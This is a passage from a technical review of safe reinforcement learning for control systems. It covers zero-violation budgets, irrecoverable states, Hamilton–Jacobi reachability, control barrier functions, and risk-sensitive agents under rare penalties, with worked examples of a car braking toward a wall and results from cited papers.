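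This split makes the requirement stricter than necessary when violations coincide. If they are independent, four risks of 0.25% give a joint risk of 0.996%, almost the full 1% allowed. But when a legged robot falls, its height, tilt, joint angles and foot forces may all leave their ranges together. In the extreme case, the four violations always occur together and the joint risk is only 0.25%. Each variable could then have been allowed the full 1%, so the split makes the requirement four times too strict.

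The split doesn't have to be equal. A designer could allow 0.7% for the variable hardest to control and 0.1% for each of the others. The designer could also avoid splitting by taking the smallest of the four margins, as in the previous section, and bounding the probability that it ever becomes negative. This handles coinciding violations correctly, but it no longer holds a more dangerous variable to a stricter standard.

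Splitting a joint risk over both variables and time leaves a very small risk for each variable at each step. For example, a 1% joint risk split evenly over four variables and 1,000 steps allows each variable a risk of 0.00025% per step. Few training runs are long enough to estimate such a small risk well.

### The case for a budget of zero

All of these forms, as normally used, leave the designer to choose how much violation to accept. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that designers should accept none for serious hazards. They accept positive budgets for soft constraints such as wear or battery use, but if a violation means hitting a person, a budget of 25 doesn't describe what anyone wants. In their view, such a budget confuses the problem specification with a setting that people tune to make the algorithm work.

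A budget of zero also simplifies the mathematics. Because costs are never negative, an average cost of zero means that violations have probability zero. Limits of zero on the expected total, its CVaR and the probability of any violation are then the same requirement, whether or not costs are discounted or the variables are pooled.

Existing algorithms often handle this budget badly. When Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), by Achiam and colleagues, can't find a feasible policy nearby, it focuses only on reducing cost, which can produce an agent that is fairly safe but achieves little. SB-TRPO requires each update to deliver only a fraction (75% in the main experiments) of the largest cost reduction available within a small change to the policy, which leaves room to improve the reward. For problems with finitely many states and actions, Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealised version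 of the method converges to the lowest achievable cost and the highest reward possible at that cost.

They tested the practical version on seven tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, against ten other algorithms whose budgets they set to zero. Each algorithm trained for 20 million steps from five random starting points. On the two tasks with speed limits, SB-TRPO completed 100% and 98% of episodes without a violation. The five navigation tasks, which use a simple robot called Point and a wheeled one called Car, were harder. In this table, a "clean" episode is one with no violation.

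| Task | SB-TRPO: clean episodes | SB-TRPO: mean cost | SB-TRPO: reward | CPO: clean episodes | CPO: mean cost | CPO: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 99% | 0.28 | 7.5 | 99% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Point Push | 79% | 8.0 | 0.43 | 77% | 5.8 | −1.6 |
| Car Push | 71% | 14 | 0.53 | 93% | 4.2 | −1.4 |
| Point Goal | 68% | 18 | 2.4 | 86% | 9.3 | −1.5 |
| Car Goal | 66% | 18 | 2.1 | 82% | 13 | −0.89 |

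SB-TRPO works better with a zero budget, in that its agents perform their tasks. But neither it nor any other algorithm comes close to zero violations on the harder tasks. On the two Goal tasks, no algorithm exceeded 89% clean episodes, and the one that reached 89% had a negative reward. Wagner and colleagues attribute this to sparse cost signals and noisy estimates, and recommend adding safeguards when the agent is in use.

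The Point Goal result also shows that a policy can meet a limit on average and still have episodes far above it. SB-TRPO's mean cost of 18 is below the conventional budget of 25, but about a third of its episodes contained violations, and those episodes must have averaged a cost of roughly 56.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, had already noted that standard methods such as CPO fail to eliminate violations even with a budget of zero. Their survey describes AutoCost, a method that searches for a better cost function by trial and selection. Agents trained with the cost functions it found had no violations after training converged, which suggests that violations stem partly from the cost signal and not only from the algorithm.

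To support their argument about tuning, Wagner and colleagues also ran the other algorithms with a violation budget of 15. On the easier tasks, the agents became much less safe without earning substantially more reward. On the harder tasks, reward rose modestly and safety clearly got worse. These results are good evidence against using a budget of 15 when the intended limit is zero, but weaker evidence that using positive budgets is mistaken in principle, since an agent that uses the violations its budget allows is following its specification.

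SB-TRPO has a tuning parameter of its own, the required fraction of the cost reduction. Varying it between 60% and 90% trades reward against safety almost linearly. This fits the SB-TRPO paper's position that tuning belongs in the algorithm and the stated goal should remain zero, but whoever sets the parameter still decides how much safety to give up for reward.

### When zero is out of reach

The main objection is that zero cost may be impossible. If random gusts of unbounded strength push a vehicle, every policy has some chance of exceeding the speed limit, so the zero-cost problem has no solution. The idealised SB-TRPO aims for the lowest achievable cost instead, but reward then matters only for choosing between policies with equal costs. Under this objective, the vehicle should give up any amount of progress for the slightest reduction in risk, and the best policy may be to stay parked.

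Small violations may also be tolerable. Engineers often set limits with a margin, so a robot that exceeds one by 1% for a tenth of a second has probably harmed no one. The zero-cost argument is most convincing when the designer has drawn the unsafe region around the catastrophe itself, and much less so for a precautionary speed limit. Even when zero risk is the right goal, trials can't prove that it has been met. It takes about 300 episodes in a row without a violation to be 95% confident that the risk is below 1% per episode.

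In *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) call strict satisfaction at every step impractical in a random environment and aim to satisfy the constraint with high probability instead. Their method, ASCPO, bounds the highest cost at any step of an episode. For a speed constraint, the cost can be the speed itself, and the bound is then the speed limit.

Learning algorithms built around sums don't handle a maximum easily, so the method rewrites the maximum as a sum. The agent tracks the highest cost so far, and each step adds only the amount by which it raises that maximum. If the speeds are 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7, the increases are 0.2, 0.3, 0 and 0.2, which add up to the maximum of 0.7.

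An earlier method from the same group, SCPO, bounded only the average of this maximum, which can still hide rare harm. If a robot's top speed is 0.8 in 90% of episodes and 2.0 in the rest, the average is 0.92. The robot satisfies a limit of 1 on average while reaching twice that speed in one episode out of ten. ASCPO therefore adds a term for how much the maximum varies:

mean + κ · variance ≤ limit

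where κ is a number that the designer chooses. If the variance never falls below some positive number ψ, the maximum stays within the limit with probability at least

1 − 1/(κ²ψ + 1)

This follows from Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a known mean and variance. The method's main attraction is that it doesn't require a model of the system. According to the survey by Zhao, He and colleagues, methods that guarantee state-wise safety usually need the system's equations, an accurate simulator, or a known bound on how sharply the system can respond. The 2024 paper reports that ASCPO handles state-wise constraints significantly better than existing methods on simulated robots.

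The guarantee can require a large margin, however. Suppose a robot's top speed varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second (a variance of 0.01). A 99% guarantee needs κ ≈ 99.5, which adds almost 1 metre per second to the mean. With a limit of 2, the robot's top speed could average only about 1. If top speeds followed a bell curve, a margin of 0.23 would be enough, but the formula has to cover every possible distribution, including very lopsided ones.

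The assumption about ψ also means that the guarantee can weaken as the robot becomes more consistent. If training reduces the standard deviation to 0.02, the same κ guarantees only about 80%, because the variance term shrinks faster than the standard deviation. Using the standard deviation in place of the variance would avoid this and remove the need for ψ, though it might be harder to bound during training. The effect of κ also depends on the units, because it multiplies a squared quantity. Measuring speed in centimetres per second makes the margin for a given κ 100 times larger.

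During training, ASCPO estimates its bounds on the mean and variance from samples, so in practice the guarantee depends on the accuracy of those estimates. The guarantee also covers each cost separately. If each of four limits has a 99% chance of holding throughout an episode, the union bound guarantees only that all four hold with a probability of at least 96%.

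## Why can a state within every limit already be unsafe?

A car is travelling at 20 metres per second toward a wall 30 metres away. It must stay below 25 metres per second and short of the wall, and it currently does both. Its brakes can reduce its speed by at most 5 metres per second each second, so it needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. Even if it brakes fully now, it will hit the wall in two seconds at 10 metres per second.

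*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) calls such a state *irrecoverable*. The state itself violates no limit, but every sequence of actions from it leads to a violation. If the car had been cruising at 20 metres per second, its last chance to brake in time came half a second earlier, at 40 metres. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the agent therefore receives the cost about 25 steps after the mistake.

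Thomas and colleagues ask the designer to specify only the violations, because identifying the irrecoverable states requires knowing how the system moves. A designer can set a position limit by looking at a floor plan, but the irrecoverable states also depend on the brakes, the tyres and the road. If rain reduces the braking deceleration to 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 50 metres to stop, even though the limits haven't changed.

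Thomas and colleagues assume that a violation follows within a fixed number of steps, H*, of entering an irrecoverable state. They also use H* to calculate how large a penalty must be. For the car, H* is at most the time needed to stop, which is 5 seconds from top speed, or 50 steps. Other systems have much longer horizons. A drone 9 kilometres from its charger with enough battery for 8 can no longer reach it, but at 10 metres per second it can fly for more than 13 minutes before the battery runs out. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues looked 10 steps ahead, on simulated robots whose typical violation was falling over.

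### Limits that nobody wrote down

If b is the strongest available braking and D the distance to the wall, the car can still stop only if

D ≥ v²/(2b)

This is the braking rule from the earlier example of a coupled region, with new numbers. A designer could choose whether to impose it in that example, but here it follows from the position limit. The wall implies a speed limit of 10 metres per second at a distance of 10 metres, 17.3 at 30 metres and 20 at 40 metres. The written limit of 25 is stricter than the implied one only beyond 62.5 metres. The position limit can also imply limits on other variables. If brakes weaken when hot, the wall also limits how hot they can safely be as the car approaches.

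Irrecoverable states can make up most of the state space. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) simulated a quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) with 13 state variables. It had to fly through a gate while keeping its linear and angular speeds within strict bounds. From random starting states, their learned controller avoided failure only 4.8% of the time. They attribute this mainly to gravity, which in most of those states would push the vertical speed past its limit whatever the rotors did. A better controller might save the drone from more states, so the true share of recoverable states could be higher, but the two other controllers they tried avoided failure only 2.1% and 0.3% of the time.

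### The largest invariant set

An *invariant set* is a set of states in which the agent can always keep the system by choosing suitable actions. The states in which a car is parked are a trivial example, since the car can stay parked. The designer usually wants the largest invariant set inside the declared safe region, because it leaves the agent the most freedom. This largest set always exists because any union of invariant sets is also invariant. From any state in the union, the agent can follow the actions that work for a set containing that state. The largest invariant set is therefore the union of all those in the safe region, which is the safe region minus its irrecoverable states.

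For the car, this set contains every state with D ≥ v²/10 and v ≤ 25. A smaller set inside it may not be invariant, even though all its states are recoverable. For example, a car at the corner of the box with D ≥ 2.5 and v ≤ 5 can stop just at the wall, but it leaves the box immediately because D falls below 2.5 as it brakes. The same happens with any box that allows forward motion at its near edge, so separate limits on position and speed can't describe an invariant set here, however cautious they are.

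*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the *allowable set*, which contains the states that meet the written requirements, from the *safe set*, which is an invariant set inside it.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability finds the largest invariant set by assigning a value to every state. The value is the worst margin along the best trajectory from that state:

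V(s) = max over policies of [ min over t ≥ 0 of h(s_t) ]

An ordinary return adds up rewards, so good steps can make up for bad ones. Using the minimum margin over time prevents this. If V(s) is positive, some policy keeps the margin positive forever, and if it is negative, no policy does.

For the car, let the margin h be the distance D. The best trajectory brakes at full strength from the start. (The calculation lets the car pass through the wall, so a negative distance is a depth beyond it.)

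| Seconds of braking | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (m/s) | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Margin D (m) | 30 | 12.5 | 0 | −7.5 | −10 |

The lowest margin is −10, so V = −10. In general, V = D − v²/10. With the speed limit included, the margin is the smaller of D and 25 − v. Braking only improves the speed margin, so V is the smaller of D − v²/10 and 25 − v.

Few robots have a stopping distance that anyone can write down. A solver therefore works backward from the limits, using an equation that *CrossSafe* (2026) gives in this form:

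V(s) = min{ h(s), max over a of V(s′) }

where s′ is the state that follows s under action a. The solver starts with V = h and applies the right-hand side to every state repeatedly. Each sweep looks one step further ahead. With one-second steps, the value of the car's starting state goes from 30 to 12.5, 0, −7.5 and −10, and then stops changing. The states with negative values spread outward from the wall until they include every irrecoverable state. The finished value function also provides a safety policy, which picks the action with the highest V(s′).

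If wind or a slippery road may interfere, the solver assumes the worst disturbance at each step. If the road might reduce the braking to 4, the car's value at 30 metres drops from −10 to −20.

### Discounting the worst margin

The equation has more than one solution, which causes trouble for reinforcement learning. Suppose no state has a margin below −50. Then a value of −60 everywhere also solves the equation, since the smaller of any margin and −60 is −60. The same is true of −70. A solver that starts from V = h avoids these false solutions, but a neural network starts from arbitrary guesses. Standard value learning relies on each update being a *contraction*, which brings any two guesses closer together by a fixed factor, so that they all end at the same answer. The update here is not a contraction, because it leaves the guesses of −60 and −70 unchanged.

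Some of the extra solutions are still useful. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that any solution that classifies at least one state as safe describes a real invariant set, though not necessarily the largest one.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, restored the contraction with a discount factor. In the notation used here, their equation is

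V(s) = (1 − γ)·h(s) + γ·min{ h(s), max over a of V(s′) }

*λ-Reachability* (2026) describes γ as the probability that the episode continues after each step. The equation has one solution, which approaches the true value as γ approaches 1. For the car with one-second steps, it gives these results at 20 metres per second:

| γ | Value at 30 m | Distance rated as enough to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +3.1 | 26.9 m |
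| 0.9 | −3.0 | 33.0 m |
| 0.99 | −9.3 | 39.3 m |
| 1 (true value) | −10 | 40 m |

At γ = 0.8, the car that can no longer stop in time counts as safe. Discounting can only raise the value, because it mixes in the present margin, which is never lower than the worst margin still to come. The length of a step also matters. With steps of 0.1 seconds, a γ of 0.99 compounds to about 0.90 over one second, so even this conventional setting can noticeably understate the stopping distance.

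Fisac and colleagues checked their learned safe sets against analytic and numerical solutions, then applied the method to simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. Most later learning methods have kept the discount γ and its trade-off. Moving γ closer to 1 makes the answer more accurate but training less stable.

Recent papers try to avoid the compromise. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) reformulates the problem so that discounting does not move the boundary between safe and unsafe states. In *Contract2Reach*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) remove the discount. They divide a fixed period into time slices and solve them from last to first. Each update averages a known value from the next slice with a still unknown value from the current one. Two guesses can differ only in the unknown value, so averaging brings them closer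 together, halving the gap when the step sizes in time and space are equal. Lee and colleagues prove that the exact version of this scheme converges to the true undiscounted value as both step sizes shrink to zero.

### Control barrier functions

A value function describes the largest invariant set. A *control barrier function* describes some invariant set, possibly a smaller one that is easier to find. It is a margin function H for which, at every state with H ≥ 0, at least one available action satisfies

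dH/dt ≥ −η·H

where dH/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and η is a positive number that the designer chooses. Far from the boundary, the margin may shrink quickly. As H approaches zero, the permitted rate also approaches zero, so the system never crosses. (Ames and colleagues allow any strictly increasing function of H that is zero at zero in place of η·H. They trace the idea to the 1940s, when Nagumo showed that a set is invariant exactly when the margin is not decreasing anywhere on its boundary.)

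The braking rule gives a barrier for the car, H = D − v²/10. The distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate a, so

dH/dt = −v − (v/5)·a

Full braking, a = −5, makes this exactly zero, which satisfies the inequality whenever H ≥ 0. The function passes the test. With η = 1, the inequality permits the following accelerations at 20 metres per second:

| Distance to wall | H | Permitted acceleration (m/s²) |
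|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 | 5 or less |
| 60 m | 20 | 0 or less |
| 50 m | 10 | −2.5 or less |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 or less |
| 30 m | −10 | −7.5 or less, which the brakes can't provide |

A controller can check each action against such an inequality and correct those that fail, although two barriers may call for incompatible accelerations.

Ames and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, any sufficiently smooth controller that satisfies the inequality keeps the system in the safe set. Such a controller also steers the system back if noise or modelling errors push it slightly outside.

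### When the limit doesn't involve the action

The rule is not to hit the wall, but using the distance D as the barrier leaves the acceleration out of the inequality. D changes at the rate −v, so the inequality becomes v ≤ η·D. Whether a car passes this test depends only on its current speed and distance, so the test can't show which accelerations are safe. *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (Xiao and Belta, 2019) describes the same problem for a car that must keep its distance from the one ahead. The *relative degree* of a limit is the number of times its margin must be differentiated before the action appears. For position it is 2, because acceleration changes speed, which then changes position.

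A *high-order* barrier treats the failed inequality as a second margin. For the car, this margin is

ψ = η₁·D − v

Its rate of change does contain the acceleration, so the controller can require dψ/dt ≥ −η₂·ψ, which works out as

a ≤ −η₁·v + η₂·(η₁·D − v)

If D and ψ both start at zero or above and the car always satisfies this condition, neither falls below zero. Xiao and Belta prove the general version, with one extra set for each extra differentiation. The guarantee covers only states that lie in all of the sets.

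The brakes may be too weak to meet this condition. On the edge of the second set, where ψ = 0, the car must brake at η₁·v. With η₁ = 0.5, a car travelling at 20 metres per second, 40 metres from the wall, is on that edge and must brake at 10 metres per second squared, twice its maximum. To keep the required braking within the car's limit of 5 at every speed up to 25 metres per second, the designer has to lower η₁ to 0.2. At 20 metres per second, the car must then stay at least 100 metres from the wall, although 40 metres would be enough for it to stop.

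Replacing η₁·D with the square root of 10·D gives the exact braking rule, but a designer would have to work out the stopping distance first to know to choose that function. Xiao and Belta also found that results depended heavily on the functions chosen in simulations of adaptive cruise control.

Breeden and Panagou (2021), in *High Relative Degree Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints*, account for actuator limits when constructing the barrier. They fix an evasive manoeuvre, such as full braking, and use the worst margin along the resulting trajectory as the barrier. When the relative degree is 2 and the system can always brake at some known minimum rate, this gives the car's formula, D − v²/(2b). Ames and colleagues describe the same construction for general manoeuvres. The barrier resembles the Hamilton–Jacobi value, but it is computed for one chosen policy, whereas the Hamilton–Jacobi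 value requires a search over all policies. A poor choice of manoeuvre makes the safe set smaller. For example, planning to brake at 4 m/s² when the car can manage 5 m/s² raises the required distance from 40 metres to 50.

### What another variable costs

The sweeps described above need a table with a value for every state. With 100 bands per variable, instead of the ten used earlier, and four bytes per value, four variables need 10⁸ cells (400 megabytes) and six need 10¹² (4 terabytes). Each sweep must also compare actions in every cell. The 13-variable quadrotor would need 10²⁶ cells, which no computer can store.

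Even with coarser bands, say ten per variable, the quadrotor's table would have 10¹³ cells. Each band of a 100-metre position range would also be 10 metres wide, too coarse to be much use for checking a stopping distance of 40 metres.

Algebraic methods can search for barriers without a grid, but they generally require polynomial dynamics, according to *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025). For larger systems, recent work mostly trains a neural network to approximate the value function or the barrier.

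### How accurate are learned value functions?

Feng and colleagues report the largest system, with 80 state variables. One uncontrolled "publisher" influences 79 controllable "subscribers". Their network wrongly rated about 2.1% of the unsafe states as safe. An exact answer exists for comparison because the system can be broken into simpler parts, but this also makes the result weaker evidence about robots whose joints all affect one another.

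*Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) reports more realistic tests, on a quadrotor with 10 state variables flying among spheres. From states that its method had rated safe, between 0.004% and 0.16% of simulated flights ended in a collision, depending on the room, compared with 0.05% to 0.60% for the best competing method. When the spheres were packed closely together, the method recovered only 79% of the reference safe set, compared with over 96% in the other rooms. The packed spheres merged into obstacles, many of them larger than any in the method's training data.

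These percentages measure volumes of state space, so they can hide errors at the boundary, where a controller most needs the right answer. Lee and colleagues compared their method with an established one, MPC-DeepReach, on a 40-variable publisher–subscriber system. MPC-DeepReach was clearly better by volume, since only 0.25% of the states it rated safe were unsafe, against 3.04% for the new method. They then compared the predicted and true boundaries on 100 two-dimensional slices. MPC-DeepReach drew the wrong number of boundary curves on 72 of them, and on nine it drew no boundary at all. The new method got the number wrong on 27 and always drew some boundary. Such slices take up almost none of a 40-dimensional space, so failures on them barely affect the volume scores. Neither method is clearly safer, because the new one rates more unsafe states as safe and MPC-DeepReach gets the boundary's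 shape wrong more often.

### What do the guarantees assume?

A network that approximates a barrier well may still fail to satisfy the inequality in some states, so a guarantee needs a further step. Feng and colleagues shrink the learned safe set until random tests show, with near certainty, that at most 1% of its states lead to a violation. For the quadrotor, the resulting set covers 3.65% of the state space, while neither of the two competing learning methods produced a set that passed. The 1% bound applies to states sampled at random, but a controller rewarded for speed may spend much of its time near the boundary, where errors are likely to be more common. The method also needs a simulator and assumes that actions and disturbances enter the equations of motion linearly.

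Another option is to prove that the network satisfies the inequality everywhere. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* describes the heavy computation this requires as arguably the main drawback of learned barriers. Its method computes upper and lower bounds on the network's output over whole regions of states, and can verify larger networks than earlier methods based on logical solvers. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) also reports better performance than existing approaches, particularly in high-dimensional systems. Such a proof may not hold for the real system if the equations of motion it uses are inaccurate.

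*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) extends the idea of a fixed evasive manoeuvre without verifying a network. The designer proves that one small region, such as a neighbourhood of steady hovering, is invariant. Reinforcement learning then trains a backup policy to reach that region quickly without breaking any limits. A state counts as safe if a simulation of the backup policy from that state reaches the region in time without breaking a limit. A badly trained backup policy shrinks the set of states counted as safe but doesn't invalidate it, because the simulation checks each state directly.

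With this method, a quadrotor with 10 state variables flew aerobatic loops with 100% safety. Yun and colleagues say that earlier methods with safety proofs work poorly or become impractical with this many variables. Their method assumes that the equations of motion are known exactly and contain no randomness, that control updates are fast enough, and that the system starts in a state from which the backup policy works.

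The guarantees get weaker when the agent has to learn how the system moves. He et al. learn a barrier from recorded transitions, without a model. They can guarantee that the constraints hold if an existing safe controller can guide the learning and the remaining error has a known bound. Without such a controller, they use reinforcement learning and offer no formal guarantee, because the learning error could in principle be unbounded.

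Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, learn how a system with random disturbances moves, along with its barrier function. They bound the probability of leaving the safe set within a fixed number of steps. An earlier bound depended on the largest possible drop in the margin in a single step, while theirs also accounts for large drops being rare.

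The new bound can be much tighter than the earlier one. Suppose the margin starts at 1, random noise moves it by about 0.02 per step, and the barrier condition lets its expected value shrink by at most 1% per step. Over 100 steps, the earlier bound puts the risk at no more than 68% if the only known limit on the drops is that the margin stays between −1 and 1. With normally distributed noise, the new bound lowers this to about 9%. It also requires a limit on how sharply the barrier and the system respond to changes, and the barrier condition must hold for the real system, though the agent can test it only in its learned model.

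## How are rare penalties defined, and why do some agents ignore them?

Crossing a limit often does no harm at all, and then one day it does a great deal. A designer can imitate this by deducting a large penalty from the reward with a small probability at each step in the unsafe region. The random fines for the speeding car were an example of such a *rare penalty*. Armengol Urpí and colleagues used the same construction for three simulated robots. In general form, it is

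r = r̄ − L · 1[q > q_L] · B

where r̄ is the task's ordinary reward, q is the state variable being watched, q_L is its limit and L is the size of the penalty. The term 1[q > q_L] equals 1 when q is over the limit and 0 otherwise. B is a fresh random draw at every step, equal to 1 with probability p and 0 the rest of the time.

These were their settings for the robots:

| Robot | Watched variable | Limit | Penalty L | Probability p | Longest episode |
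|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) | Forward speed | 4 or 10 | 70 | 0.1 | 200 steps |
| Walker2D | Torso pitch, either way | 0.5 radians | 30 | 0.1 | 500 steps |
| Hopper | Torso pitch, either way | 0.1 radians | 50 | 0.1 | 500 steps |

HalfCheetah has two limits because the agents learned from recordings of two runners, a half-trained one and an expert. For Walker2D and Hopper, a pitch of twice the limit counts as a fall and ends the episode, so the penalties apply when the robot has leaned past the limit but not yet fallen.

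The penalty on HalfCheetah represents the robot breaking, but the simulated robot never breaks. It keeps running at full speed and can incur the penalty again on the next step.

### Why the average favours speeding

For the car, L is 25 and p is 0.2, so the average penalty per speeding step is 5. The 23-step trip at full throttle has 12 steps that begin above speed 1, so its average return is 370 − 230 − 60 = 80. The 30-step trip at speed 1 always has a return of 370 − 300 = 70. An agent that maximises the average return should prefer speeding, by 10.

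Armengol Urpí and colleagues trained three kinds of agent on this task. D4PG maximised the average return, while RAAC and WCPG maximised the 10% CVaR, which is the average return over the worst tenth of trips. The results average five trained agents of each kind over 1,000 test runs.

| Agent | Mean return | CVaR (worst 10%) | Steps above the limit | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4PG | 79.8 | 15.6 | 13 | 24 |
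| WCPG | 79.8 | 15.8 | 13 | 24 |
| RAAC | 48.0 | 48.0 | 0 | 33 |

The step counts for the two speeding agents are one higher than in the calculation above, probably because they include the moment of arrival. The returns match the calculation closely. With 12 chances of a fine at 20% each, the car gets 2.4 fines on an average trip and about five on the worst tenth of trips, which gives a CVaR of 15.9.

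RAAC's trip is nine steps longer than D4PG's, which lowers its reward by 90 but avoids 60 in expected fines. This net loss of 30 accounts for nearly all of the gap of 32 between their means. But RAAC also drives more slowly than the limit requires. A perfect law-abiding driver would score 70, so obeying the limit lowers the score by only about 10, and most of the gap comes from imperfect learning.

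D4PG accounts for the penalties, which average 5 per step, but speeding still gives it a higher expected return. The designer could change this by raising the penalty, as the next section discusses, or by changing what the agent maximises.

### CVaR as an objective

To maximise CVaR, an agent needs to know the spread of its possible returns as well as their average. RAAC trains a network, the *critic*, to estimate the return at any quantile. Its estimate at 0.05, for instance, should be a return that 5% of episodes fall below. CVaR is the average of these values over the lowest share α:

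CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α F⁻¹(τ) dτ

where Z is the return and F⁻¹(τ) is its value at quantile τ. In practice, RAAC averages the critic's estimates at eight random quantiles between 0 and 0.1, and adjusts the policy to raise the result.

CVaR can also be read as a pessimistic average, the lowest mean one can get by changing the probabilities of the outcomes without raising any of them by more than a factor of 1/α. At α = 0.1, an agent may therefore treat a disaster with a one-in-ten chance as certain.

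The tenfold increase applies in full only if the agent faces the risk once, because penalties average out over many steps. The car's fines are only about twice as high on the worst tenth of trips as on average. If HalfCheetah stays above its limit for all 200 steps, it receives 20 penalties on average and about 28 in the worst tenth of episodes, or 40% more. Its chance of receiving none is less than one in a billion. Although the penalty is rare per step, a robot that speeds constantly receives a fairly predictable total, so CVaR differs much less from the mean.

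### Why the Gaussian method also failed

WCPG is also designed to be cautious, but it drove exactly like D4PG. It assumes that returns follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, and learns only the mean and variance. Armengol Urpí and colleagues point out that a trip with at most 13 risky steps is too short for the total fine to be approximately Gaussian. They say that WCPG underestimated the variance at full throttle and so overestimated the CVaR.

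The shape of the distribution can explain only a little of this. The true standard deviation of the return at full throttle is about 35. A Gaussian with that spread and a mean of 80 has a 10% CVaR of 19, against the true 16, and both are far below the 70 available within the limit. WCPG's estimate of the standard deviation had to be below about 18 for full throttle to score better than even RAAC's 48. (These figures ignore discounting.) So its main problem must have been a badly wrong variance estimate, which a more accurate distribution shape would not have fixed.

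### The worst tenth of what?

Like most such methods, RAAC applies CVaR at every step to the return from that step onward. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, object that this doesn't maximise the CVaR of the whole episode's return. Their alternative does, which requires adding the reward collected so far to the state.

An agent that considers the whole trip can behave in the opposite way to one that looks only forward. Suppose that one car trip in ten starts with a delay that reduces the return by 500. Those trips will be the worst tenth whatever the car does next, so the CVaR of the whole trip is their average return. Speeding raises that average by 10, so an agent maximising this CVaR should speed after a delay. An agent that looks only forward would ignore the past delay and stay within the speed limit.

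Moghimi and Ku regard the whole-episode version as easier to interpret, which is probably true for an investment portfolio, one of their test cases. It looks worse for a safety limit, because the agent goes back to ignoring rare penalties on trips that have already gone badly. The whole-episode version also doesn't measure how well the other 90% of trips go. Moghimi and Ku address this second problem by maximising a weighted mix of the mean and CVaR.

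### Robots that learn from logs

The robot experiments were *offline*, meaning that the agent learned from a fixed log of states, actions and rewards without trying actions itself. The researchers had added the random penalties to this log. Offline learning makes unfamiliar actions dangerous because the critic has no data on them and may greatly overestimate their value. O-RAAC, the offline version of RAAC, therefore starts from an action like those in the log and makes a limited adjustment to improve CVaR. This table compares it with O-D4PG, an offline agent that maximises the mean.

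| Log | O-RAAC: CVaR | O-RAAC: mean | O-D4PG: CVaR | O-D4PG: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 214 | 331 | 66 | 341 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 595 | 1,180 | 556 | 1,010 |
| Walker2D, medium | 751 | 1,282 | 31 | 308 |
| Walker2D, expert | 1,172 | 2,006 | 773 | 1,870 |
| Hopper, medium | 1,416 | 1,482 | 1,008 | 1,098 |
| Hopper, expert | 980 | 1,385 | 606 | 783 |

O-RAAC has a better CVaR than O-D4PG on all six logs and a better mean on five, although O-D4PG was trained to maximise the mean. The exception is HalfCheetah's medium log, where O-D4PG has a slightly better mean. Only that result resembles the car's trade-off.

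For Hopper and Walker2D, part of the reason is that leaning leads to falling, and a fallen robot gets no further reward. On Hopper's medium log, O-RAAC stayed up for 499 of 500 steps on average and O-D4PG for 359. HalfCheetah's episodes can't end early, but its penalty averages 7 per speeding step, while the standard task adds only about 1 to the reward per step for each extra metre per second. Even an agent that maximises only average reward therefore does better at the limit of 4 m/s than at 5 m/s.

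O-D4PG still sped on the medium log. Most of the recorded behaviour was in the unsafe region, and O-D4PG stayed close to that behaviour. A robot that held a speed of 4 throughout would earn about 700 or 800, and neither agent earned half that. O-D4PG seems to have ignored the penalties because it learned poorly from the log, not because speeding was worth them.

Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani (2021), in *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, give a clearer example of this. Their agents had to move a point to a goal quickly, and crossing a marked circle triggered a large penalty with small probability. Ma and colleagues trained two versions of their method, CODAC, on logged data from an agent that maximised mean return and often cut through the circle. They tested each version over 100 episodes.

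| Agent | Mean return | Median return | CVaR (worst 10%) | Steps inside the circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that produced the log | −7.69 | −3.82 | −49.9 | 94 |
| CODAC, maximising the mean | −8.60 | −4.05 | −52.0 | 108 |
| CODAC, maximising CVaR | −6.05 | −4.89 | −14.7 | 0 |

Going around the circle has both the best mean and the best CVaR, so the two agents that cut through it failed at their own objective. Cutting through is better only by the median, the score of a typical trip. Ma and colleagues discuss a third method that made the same mistake, and suggest that the mean is very sensitive to rare outcomes that may be missing from the training data. An agent that has seen few penalties will estimate the value of cutting through mostly from typical trips.

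The log contained no examples of the safe behaviour that the CVaR agent learned. Maximising CVaR worked less reliably when Ma and colleagues tried the rare penalties of Armengol Urpí and colleagues. On Walker2D's medium log, CODAC had a CVaR of 1,159 when it maximised the mean, but only 902 when it maximised CVaR. Ma and colleagues think that CVaR estimates may be too noisy for stable training. They also found that mean and CVaR tended to rise and fall together on these logs, which fits the table of robot results above.

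### The same recipe with other numbers

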